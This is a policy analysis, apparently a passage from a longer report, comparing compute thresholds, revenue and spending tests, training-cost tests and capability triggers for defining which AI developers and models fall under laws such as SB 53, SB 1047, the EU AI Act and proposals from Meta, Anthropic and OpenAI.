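Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), argues that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim later wrote with Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne van Arsdale and Christoph Winter, calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". These defenders agree that compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can erode a threshold, so they want a way to update it. They prefer compute to the alternatives because a developer can estimate it before training, an official can check it afterwards, and the cost of large runs keeps small companies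 and universities out of scope.

A filter has to be easy to apply and select most of the dangerous models, but it doesn't have to rank models by danger. If Meta were right that compute and risk are uncorrelated, a cutoff that selected the largest tenth of models would find only a tenth of the dangerous ones, no better than choosing models at random. The evidence on capability suggests that a compute cutoff would do much better.

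This is a good answer to the complaint that cutoffs cover harmless models, if the second stage can exempt them. The EU's law allows this, since a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's law has no such stage, so a developer above 10^26 operations must meet the law's requirements even if its tests find nothing alarming. The answer helps less with dangerous models below the cutoff, because they never reach the second stage. Regulators need another way to cover those, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model based on its capabilities.

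Meta's preferred evaluations fit into this scheme better than Meta implied. Compute can help regulators choose which of the thousands of new models to evaluate, and it can help before a model exists, when evaluation is impossible. Evaluations can then provide information that compute can't. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute cutoffs but still want clear numerical lines of some kind, warning that a qualitative test with many parts would leave developers too uncertain about whether a law applied to them.

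### What Meta stood to gain

When Meta answered the NTIA, its largest released language model was Llama 2 70B. Training it took less than a hundredth of the compute threshold in Biden's executive order. The estimates below apply the usual formula for training compute to the figures Meta published.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10^23 | No | No |
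| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025, not released | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

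The American cutoff would have covered none of these models, and the European one would have covered only one released model. The European cutoff might also have covered Maverick, because Meta trained it partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs. Running Behemoth over all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If a regulator counted those operations toward Maverick's total, Maverick would exceed the European cutoff too.

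Meta's interest in defeating the 10^26 threshold therefore came from the models it had yet to build. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much compute as Llama 3. Ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10^26, well over the threshold. Biden's order would then have required Meta to report its safety test results and the measures it took to protect the model's weights, even though Meta planned to publish the weights.

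Shared evaluation standards would have suited Meta better than compute thresholds, and it was well placed to influence them. Its submission noted that the industry consortium MLCommons was already standardising safeguards Meta had released, including Llama Guard. It also cited release guidance from the Partnership on AI, whose board had a Meta vice-president as vice-chair. Meta's interest does not make its argument wrong, and Hooker reached similar conclusions at Cohere, although Cohere also trained models much smaller than the largest American ones.

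The NTIA's July 2024 report recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for now, which was most of what Meta had asked for.

### Whom a rule on uses would burden

Colorado's 2024 AI act is an example of a rule based on how a system is used, regardless of its training compute. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the act treats a system as high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" in one of a few areas, including employment, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare.

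Suppose a regional lender adapts Llama 3.3 70B to screen loan applications. Under a 10^26 cutoff, neither Meta nor the lender has any duties. A rule like Colorado's imposes duties on the lender and on any software firm that built the screening tool for it. If Meta had trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the cutoff would cover Meta but not the lender, while the rule on uses would still apply to the lender. Meta's proposal would therefore have moved much of the burden from a few developers to a large number of their customers, many of them small. Meta would bear that burden only where its own products fell within the regulated uses, and a general chatbot in WhatsApp mostly isn't used for decisions such as mortgage approvals.

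This allocation seems right for unfair lending, since the lender knows the applicants and chooses how much weight to give the model. It works badly for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address. A person who uses an open-weight model to plan a cyberattack is already breaking the law and will not comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment. Meta's licence prohibits a range of harmful uses, but the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are especially unlikely to follow it. A legislature can adopt both kinds of rule, as the EU has done.

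### From SB 1047 to the reviews of 2026

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 1047. The bill combined the 10^26 cutoff with a test of training cost, but Sherman's objections, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, concern the duties it would impose. He called the obligations on open-source providers unrealistic and argued that the bill would discourage startups from building on open models. Wiener replied that it didn't cover startups or ban open-sourcing. Both could be right, because a startup with no duties under the bill can still suffer if Meta stops publishing models.

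Sherman also complained that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill would require. This is a fair objection to mandatory testing, but it also applies to Meta's own proposal. Three months earlier, Meta had proposed basing thresholds on standard evaluations instead of a compute cutoff, and by its own account those evaluations did not yet exist.

By March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, the 10^26 reporting rule was gone and Meta was worried about export controls on open models instead. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, most of Meta's submission argued for open-source AI, and it warned that such controls would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. A Biden-era export rule then awaiting enforcement used a 10^26 cutoff, but it exempted openly published weights, and the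 Trump administration withdrew it that May.

Meta's dispute with the EU was also about duties. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance with the rules for general-purpose models. He said the code introduced legal uncertainties and measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Llama 3.1 405B remained in the systemic-risk class despite the refusal, though the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. When Newsom signed SB 53, which includes the 10^26 cutoff, that September, a Meta spokesman called the law a positive step.

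In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which, unlike the Llama models, it kept closed (The Next Web, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, 2026). The New York Times reported on 23 June that the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary government review. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, by Mickle, Tan and Frenkel, cited four people familiar with the request, who said that Meta was the only major US developer without such an agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models. A Meta spokesman, Francis Brennan, did not dispute this and said the company was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". A Commerce Department spokesman described the talks as routine.

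So Meta had not refused a review, but it was last in line for one from the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, Meta had urged the government to fund the institute adequately. The common standards Meta had hoped for were not ready either. One person involved in the process told Mickle and colleagues it was unclear what standards the models would have to meet. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and other developers met in Washington on 4 August to go over a draft review framework, which the government kept secret.

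Zuckerberg set out Meta's position on 10 August in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* quotes him as preferring close collaboration with the government to "a rigid process and review timeline". In the essay, he warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors. He also proposed that developers give the government partly trained versions of new models. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* explains that officials could then find and fix security problems without holding up a release. Officials would get access earlier than in a review of the finished model, but they would have no power to delay its release.

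Little evidence suggests that keeping Muse Spark closed changed Meta's view of compute thresholds. In 2026 Meta complained about delay and rigid procedure, and Trump's June order contained no compute figure. Keeping the model closed was also consistent with Meta's 2024 statement to the NTIA that publishing a model might not always make business sense. The closed period was short. By August Meta had released the weights of Muse Glimmer and, according to Fortune (2026), planned to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

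Meta's exposure to a compute cutoff may well have changed. Mickle and colleagues describe Muse Spark as nearly matching the models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its training took close to or more than 10^26 operations. If it took more, California's full duties apply to Meta, because the company's revenue is far above $500 million.

By then, Meta's opposition extended beyond thresholds. Platformer reported in August that the company had created four political action committees to oppose state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. In a call with Trump in the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg raised concerns about a proposed national AI regulator. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of the two models under discussion as a body that AI companies would fund to oversee themselves.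 *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) adds that Trump placed the call, and that Zuckerberg argued for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach rather than asking him to drop the plan.

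## Revenue and spending tests

Meta wanted evaluations to replace compute cutoffs. Anthropic has proposed keeping the cutoffs and adding a test of the developer's finances. The main purpose of such a test is to exempt small companies, but which companies it exempts depends on what revenue or spending it counts. A company can take in billions without selling any AI, or spend billions on AI before it earns anything.

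### Anthropic's figures in 2025 and 2026

On 7 July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed disclosure duties for only the largest developers of the most capable models. It listed computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue and research spending as ways to distinguish them. The only figures it gave were either annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. Anthropic described these as examples from its internal discussions and asked startups what the thresholds should be.

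The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June contains a firmer rule:

covered developer = (C > 10^25 FLOP) AND (R > $500 million OR S > $1 billion)

Here C is the training compute of the developer's largest model, R is its annual AI-derived revenue, and S is its annual spending on AI research and development. As written, the formula excludes any developer whose models all fall below 10^25, whatever its revenue or spending. If the brackets were moved to make it (C AND R) OR S, it would cover a company that spent $2 billion a year on AI research but had trained only small models.

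| Element | July 2025 examples | June 2026 rule | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No figure | More than 10^25 | Exempts developers of smaller models |
| Revenue | About $100 million, of any kind | More than $500 million, from AI | Narrower |
| Research spending | About $1 billion, of any kind | More than $1 billion, on AI | Narrower for companies with other research |
| Capital spending | About $1 billion | No test | Narrower |

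All the financial changes narrowed the rule. A startup with $200 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would have met the example revenue threshold in the 2025 proposal but falls outside the 2026 rule. Anthropic would still be covered because it is well above both financial thresholds. The duties also grew heavier, as the 2025 proposal was about disclosure and the 2026 framework also calls for independent evaluation and some legal means of blocking or deterring dangerous deployments.

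California's SB 53 used the same two revenue figures in turn. A State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to the bill in July 2025, shortly after Anthropic published its examples. By September the figure was $500 million, the amount Anthropic proposed nine months later. Anthropic's 2026 rule and SB 53's upper tier each cover some companies that the other does not. The upper tier would cover a retailer with $30 billion in sales, $200 million in AI revenue, $600 million in AI research spending and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's rule would not. A laboratory with $700 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be covered only by Anthropic's rule.

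Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also says that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

### Which money counts

Gross revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already report it in their accounts. It has to include the revenue of affiliates, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as anyone who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with the developer.

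AI-derived revenue is harder to measure. Suppose a software company has 10 million customers and raises its monthly price from $20 to $25 when it adds an AI assistant. If the regulator counts only the increase, the company earns $600 million a year from AI. If it counts the whole subscription, the figure is $3 billion. If the company persuades the regulator that the increase only covered rising costs, the figure is zero. Anthropic's framework doesn't define the term, and its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, refers instead to "AI-related revenue", which sounds broader. An advertising business that uses AI to choose which advertisements people see could count nearly all its income as AI-related, but much less of it as derived from AI.

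A revenue test also has to specify the period it covers. California's SB 53 uses the preceding calendar year, while Anthropic says only "annual". A company whose AI revenue rises by $5 million each month, from $10 million in January to $65 million in December, earns $450 million over the year. At December's rate, it would earn $780 million a year. SB 53 would keep this company out of the upper tier for another full year, regardless of the size of its models.

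A spending test can cover a developer before it has customers, and spending varies widely among developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Two Chinese developers disclosed much smaller amounts when they listed in Hong Kong: $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June. These figures exclude salaries, but even if other costs tripled the totals, both companies would have spent well under $1 billion.

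Developers that follow the leaders can spend less because they know which ideas worked. MiniMax spent about 23 per cent of its research computing budget on the final training runs of released models, compared with about 10 per cent at OpenAI, which fits that explanation. Z.ai's 12 per cent fits it less well, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Still, a $1 billion spending test could miss a capable developer that keeps its costs down, and only the revenue test could then cover it.

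Spending also depends on whether a developer rents or buys its chips. A laboratory that rents 80,000 chips all year at $2.25 an hour pays about $1.6 billion. A rival that bought the same number for $3 billion and spread the cost over five years in its accounts would record $600 million a year. The two could do the same research, but only the first would exceed a $1 billion threshold.

The capital-spending test that Anthropic floated in 2025 would have covered the chip buyer in the year of the purchase. On its own, a capital-spending test misses developers that rent computing, such as MiniMax, which uses only cloud services for its research. It also covers companies that build data centres for others and train no models. A law could instead count the full price of chips bought for research in the year they are purchased, but this rule would have to be written into it.

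### An advertising company, a laboratory and a university

Three invented developers show how much the choice of measure matters.

- The advertising company has $40 billion in revenue, of which $200 million comes from AI subscriptions. It spends $6 billion a year on AI research and $15 billion on capital equipment, and its largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.
- The laboratory has no product and no revenue. It spends $1.5 billion of investors' money a year on AI research, nearly all of it on salaries and rented chips, and its largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations.
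- The university receives $6 billion a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. It spends $150 million on AI research and $700 million on buildings and equipment, and earns $5 million from AI licences. Its largest model took 5 × 10^23 operations.

| Test | Advertising company | Laboratory | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue with affiliates over $500 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI-derived revenue over $500 million | No | No | No |
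| AI research spending over $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capital spending over $1 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute over 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's 2026 rule | Yes | Yes | No |

A gross revenue test gives the oddest result, because it covers the university but not the laboratory. A test of AI-derived revenue covers none of these organizations if the regulator counts only direct sales of AI. Anthropic's rule therefore covers the advertising company and the laboratory only through its spending test. Without that test, the rule would bind Anthropic, which earns its revenue by selling AI, but exempt a rival that funded the same work from advertising.

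Anthropic's rule would no longer cover the laboratory if it cut its research budget to $900 million, even though its model would be as dangerous as before. The university would stay outside the rule even if a donor paid for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations. That protects academic research, but it also leaves out any dangerous model that such a run produced.

### Tests of what one model cost

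Some bills set a spending threshold for training a single model, regardless of the developer's revenue or other spending. California's SB 1047 originally used only a cutoff of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that an amendment meant to offset falling prices also required the computing to have cost at least $100 million. The final bill required developers to calculate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

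The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), the liability bill, joins the same two figures with "or". It doesn't specify how to calculate a model's "compute cost". A developer that owns its chips could argue for counting only electricity and wear, which may come to less than the market rent for those chips. It's also unclear whether the cost of a failed training run counts.

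OpenAI supported SB 3444, which shields the developers it covers from liability for mass casualties or $1 billion in damage if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and follow the protocol. The shield does not apply if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (Tech Newsday, April 2026) quoted OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice as saying that such approaches focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems". Because the bill benefits the developers it covers, a broader definition of a covered developer would protect more companies. OpenAI's support for it is therefore weak evidence of whom the company would want a law with heavier duties to cover.

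Under this definition, a developer that spends $90 million training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations can't claim the protection, but one that wastes enough money to push the same run above $100 million can. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* status page, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. That July, Illinois enacted SB 315, which has no training-cost test.

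### What 10^25 and 10^26 operations cost

Denain and Wu convert training compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed, they use 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. They assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

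At 25 per cent, a value from the middle of the range above, one chip performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600, or 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 operations therefore needs about 11.2 million chip-hours, which cost $25 million at the mid-range price of $2.25 an hour. Ten times as many operations cost $253 million.

Renting newer chips doesn't necessarily make the run cheaper. The investor Tunguz reported that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. The last two rows below use those prices, a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 and 25 per cent utilisation.

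| Chip and assumptions | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H800, 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | $12 million | $120 million |
| H800, 25% utilisation, $2.25 an hour | $25 million | $253 million |
| H800, 15% utilisation, $3.00 an hour | $56 million | $562 million |
| B200, 25% utilisation, $2.31 an hour | $11 million | $114 million |
| B200, 25% utilisation, $4.95 an hour | $24 million | $244 million |

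In every row, 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million and 10^25 operations cost less. For runs between those sizes, the price of chips can determine whether a training-cost test applies. A run of 6 × 10^25 operations on B200s would have cost $68 million at the early March price and $147 million six weeks later. If the market price counts under SB 3444, the resulting model would have been a frontier model only on the later date.

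Training cost also depends on the training method. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts. At 10 per cent utilisation and $2.25 an hour, 10^25 operations cost $63 million instead of $25 million. A training-cost test therefore gives more weight to reinforcement learning operations than a compute cutoff, which counts every operation equally.

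These are the costs of one successful run, and a year of research costs much more. At the three companies Denain and Wu examined, final training runs accounted for between 10 and 23 per cent of research computing budgets. If a developer's only final run in a year used 10^25 operations and cost $25 million, those shares would imply a research computing budget of roughly $110 million to $260 million. For a run of 10^26 operations, the budget would be between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion.

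Crossing the 10^25 compute threshold in Anthropic's rule appears to take a much smaller budget than the $1 billion in its spending test. Most developers that spend $1 billion a year on general-purpose models will probably have crossed 10^25 already, so the compute condition changes little for them. It mainly exempts companies that divide a large budget among many small or specialised models. The financial tests determine whether the rule covers a developer with a single 10^25 model and modest sales.

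### How dollar lines and compute lines move

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance of AI chips per dollar has been rising by about 49 per cent a year, after inflation. If rental prices follow, a fixed number of dollars buys more training compute each year. The next table starts from the middle H800 estimate for 2026.

| Year | Training compute that $100 million buys | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
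|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.0 × 10^25 | $25 million | $253 million |
| 2028 | 8.8 × 10^25 | $11 million | $114 million |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10^26 | $5 million | $51 million |

Epoch AI's range of 36 to 66 per cent a year would put the 2030 cost of 10^26 operations between $33 million and $74 million. Rents can also rise for a time, as the increase in B200 prices shows.

On the middle estimate, the cost of 10^26 operations falls below $100 million around the middle of 2028. Until then, the dollar test in SB 1047 would have exempted no developer who met the compute test. Afterwards it would have exempted more and more developers, which was the amendment's purpose. Under SB 3444, meeting either test is enough. Its dollar test currently covers models from about 4 × 10^25 operations upwards, but after 2028 the 10^26 cutoff would be easier to reach.

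Adjusting the $100 million figure for inflation has little effect compared with a 49 per cent improvement in chips. The adjustment keeps the figure constant in real terms, which is the assumption used in the table.

A fixed dollar threshold still becomes outdated as the largest models grow more expensive, though more slowly than a compute threshold does. Epoch AI (2026) reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the cost of the most expensive training run, adjusted for inflation, has risen about tenfold in total since GPT-4 in 2023. A $100 million threshold that would have covered only the largest runs of 2023 will therefore cover a growing number of models below the frontier.

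Revenue tests have the same problem when an industry grows. An opponent of the Illinois law, quoted in WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, argued that as AI spreads, $500 million in revenue "is actually not that much money". Anthropic's annual review might help, but its inflation adjustment wouldn't, because AI companies' sales can grow much faster than prices.

### The case for regulating companies

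Ball and Ramakrishnan want coverage to depend mainly on the company. Their paper appeared on the same day as Anthropic's 2025 proposal, after Ball had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It offers sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on AI research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. Counting planned spending lets the law cover a new laboratory before it finishes its first large model, which a test of last year's revenue can't do.

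They object to training compute, not to proxies in general, because they expect it to become a worse guide to capability and harder to define. Some difficulties, such as how to count synthetic data, are already familiar, but others are still to come. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing that customers use might count as training. If a covered model discovers a better design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the cutoff, a law would have to specify whether the new model is also covered. Two states with the same cutoff could decide differently, so a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

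Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might do what one large model can. A capable model without dangerous biological knowledge might work with a weaker model that has it. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulating drugs one at a time makes more sense because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

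This is a strong argument for duties that cover the whole company, but it doesn't settle how to choose which companies to cover. A law could apply to any developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and then regulate its security, staff and internal procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step.

Their case for a financial threshold is more about administration. They expect the set of frontier companies to change more slowly than the models, and think legislators without technical training can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods. A high threshold would also exempt startups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies.

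The definitions may cause more trouble than their proponents expect. The same engineers and chips can support both a general-purpose model and an advertising system, and someone has to divide the cost between them. The proponents' sample wording identifies the relevant research by what the resulting models should be able to do, including reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The definition of spending therefore retains some of the uncertainty they wanted to avoid.

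Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a developer might split its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, such a split would be easy to notice. The second objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers with much smaller budgets. They think regulating the largest companies would still be necessary then, but admit they have no very good answer for the smaller developers.

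### The case for keeping compute

Three months earlier, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had commented in a personal capacity on a draft report for California's working group on frontier AI. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), they agreed with the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are "at present" preferable to thresholds based on the developer. In their view, the special problems of general-purpose models come from the models, while the companies that make them vary a great deal.

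Their main reason is that training compute still correlates strongly with advanced capabilities. The growing use of compute to run models weakens this correlation less than one might expect, though Ball and Ramakrishnan regard it as a serious problem for cutoffs. Arnold and Bernardo point out that when two models get the same amount of compute to answer a question, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. A cutoff can therefore still help rank models even if it no longer predicts exactly what each can do.

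They also consider compute hard to evade and, for most developers, clear enough in practice. Its main weakness, in their view, is that a cutoff doesn't adapt by itself. They criticise SB 1047's final version for allowing its thresholds to be updated only for inflation. To protect small companies, they suggest explicit carve-outs, lighter duties for some developers, or a procedure for exempting a model that has been in use for months without contributing materially to the risk in question.

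The two sides are closer than their preferred measures suggest. Arnold and Bernardo want compute combined with something else, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are willing to consider a test that requires both a large model and large spending. Anthropic's 2026 rule has that form. Because it requires both, it omits a rich developer whose dangerous model needed little compute and a poor developer whose dangerous model needed a lot.

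Microsoft's objection that investment is a weaker proxy than compute applies most directly to training-cost tests. Its *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* compares ways to judge a single model, including by the amount invested in training it. The conversion above supports the objection. The same 10^25 operations can cost $12 million or $56 million depending on how efficiently the developer uses its chips, and spending more because of inefficiency does not make the model more capable.

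A company's yearly spending is an even poorer guide to any one of its models, since most of the money goes on other things. Ball and Ramakrishnan can accept this because they use spending to choose which companies to examine and would assess models later. But it means a spending test can't replace a compute test in a law whose duties are triggered by a particular model, as the EU's are.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that compute cutoffs already spare startups, because compute tracks cost closely enough that only the largest developers cross them. That argument depends on the cutoff rising over time, as the article assumes. A fixed cutoff at 10^26 still exempts anyone who can't spend more than about $100 million on one training run. A run at 10^25 costs about $25 million, and the price is falling. A well-funded startup can afford that, so at that level exempting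 small companies depends mainly on the financial tests.

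## Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a coverage threshold that a model meets when tests show that it can do specified things, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. Revenue and spending tests instead sort companies by size, and compute cutoffs sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. Microsoft has called capability tests the best measure in principle, OpenAI has used the idea in a federal proposal, and Anthropic thinks the law may need it later. None of the three has proposed a particular test and score for the law to use.

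### From a test to a legal duty

A legislature could choose the tests and write them into the law, but tests go out of date quickly. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft listed saturation and turnover among the reasons companies can't yet rely fully on benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the top that it no longer separates them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that Congress often handles such problems by setting a broad definition and letting an agency issue and update a more detailed one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) would give this job to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in consultation with companies.

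Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the field still needed to reach a point where "we're all talking the same language around how you do an eval," Alder reported for FedScoop. Kratsios added that a good evaluation will depend on the industry a model is meant for. Industry-specific evaluation makes sense for a medical or legal product, but a trigger for catastrophic risk has to apply to models whose developers had no particular industry in mind.

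The law must also say who runs the tests. The developer knows its model best but benefits from a low score, and a private assessor depends on the developer for its fee. Government testers have neither conflict, but they need staff and access. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) observes that private assessors are most useful when there are too many products for officials to examine. Since there are roughly five frontier developers, Khan thinks the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and more independently. This argument gets weaker as a trigger covers more companies.

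Choosing a threshold score is hard because results depend partly on luck and on how the test is run. Suppose the law covers any model that solves at least 60 per cent of 200 hacking tasks. A model that would solve 58 per cent of such tasks in the long run has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching 60 per cent on a given test by luck. The number of attempts matters even more. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time. An attacker who can see whether an attack worked needs only one success, so ten attempts may be the more realistic test, but the law has to specify the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. It also has to account for refusals, because a model that refuses to write an attack program will fail the task even if it is capable of writing one.

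A capability trigger for updated models must specify which earlier version to compare them with. Suppose a developer must retest a model whenever its score rises by five points, and each monthly update adds two. If the law compares each version with the one before, the developer never has to retest. If it compares each version with the last one tested, the third update requires a new test. Under either rule, the developer can't know how much the score has changed without testing, so it needs an easily measured proxy, such as added compute. The EU uses added compute when one company modifies another's model, but this measure misses improvements that take little computing.

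### Testing a model to learn whether one must test it

A developer learns whether its model meets a capability trigger only by testing it. If the law requires tests only for models that meet the trigger, developers have a reason not to test. A startup that never tests has no score, so on paper it has no obligations. A more careful startup that does test may have to give the state a safety framework and a yearly audit.

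A capability trigger takes effect late, because no one can test a model until it is at least partly trained. Duties to protect a model's weights from theft would be most useful from the start of training, but a trigger based on the finished model can't impose them that early.

A low compute cutoff can serve as the first screen, because making everyone take even a short test would burden thousands of organisations whose models are harmless. Developers above the cutoff must test their models, and only those whose models reach the specified score take on the heavier duties. In a hypothetical year, developers release 1,000 models, of which 12 are dangerous, and the tests are always right.

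| Rule | Models tested to decide coverage | Models with full duties | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff of 10^26 alone | 0 | 20, of which 8 are dangerous | 4 |
| Capability trigger alone | 1,000 | 12 | 0 |
| Capability trigger above 10^25 | 60 | 10 | 2 |
| Capability trigger above 10^24 | 200 | 11 | 1 |

The screen can be low because a harmless model that crosses it burdens its developer with only one test. In this example, lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 finds one more dangerous model but requires 140 more tests. If each test cost $50,000, the extra tests would cost $7 million, which seems cheap for finding a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, though less so if the tests were often wrong.

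The EU's AI Act combines compute and capability in a different order. It covers any model above its compute cutoff unless the developer shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. This gives the developer a reason to test, because a low score can exempt the model. Anthropic's 2026 rule has no such exemption, so test results would not affect coverage.

### The scope of OpenAI's blueprint

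OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June 2026, returns to the capability threshold that the company's leaders raised in 2023. It gives much more detail about the duties than about who would have to meet them. It describes the scope of its main testing and auditing duties in three ways, none of which includes a number.

| Duty | Whom it would cover | Apparent kind of test |
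|---|---|---|
| CAISI evaluation before public release | "the most capable frontier models" | Compares models with one another |
| Yearly audit by an outside firm | "Large frontier developers" | Probably company size and training compute |
| Periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified firms | Frontier developers "above specified capability thresholds" | Compares a model with a fixed standard |

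The wording on audits is the easiest to interpret. It uses "large frontier developer," the state laws' term for their upper tier. OpenAI wants those laws to be the foundation for a federal law, so it probably had their definition in mind, though it doesn't adopt the figures in that definition.

"Most capable" is a relative standard, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and calls this a moving benchmark. Suppose a score of 60 on a hacking test marks a real danger, and the best model scores 60 this year. Next year the best model scores 90 and a startup's model scores 60. A fixed trigger at 60 would then cover the startup, but a relative trigger set ten points below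 the leader would not, even though the startup's model can do everything that worried officials a year earlier. Whether the startup should be covered depends on its model's marginal risk, the question Meta raised. If better models are already on sale, the startup's adds little risk, unless their developers guard them well and the startup doesn't.

Under OpenAI's wording, the startup might have to undergo periodic assessments but not an evaluation before release. Larch, the small laboratory with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations, would need the CAISI evaluation if its model were among the best, but it would be too small for the audit. A large company with lagging models would have to pay for audits but might never need the evaluation.

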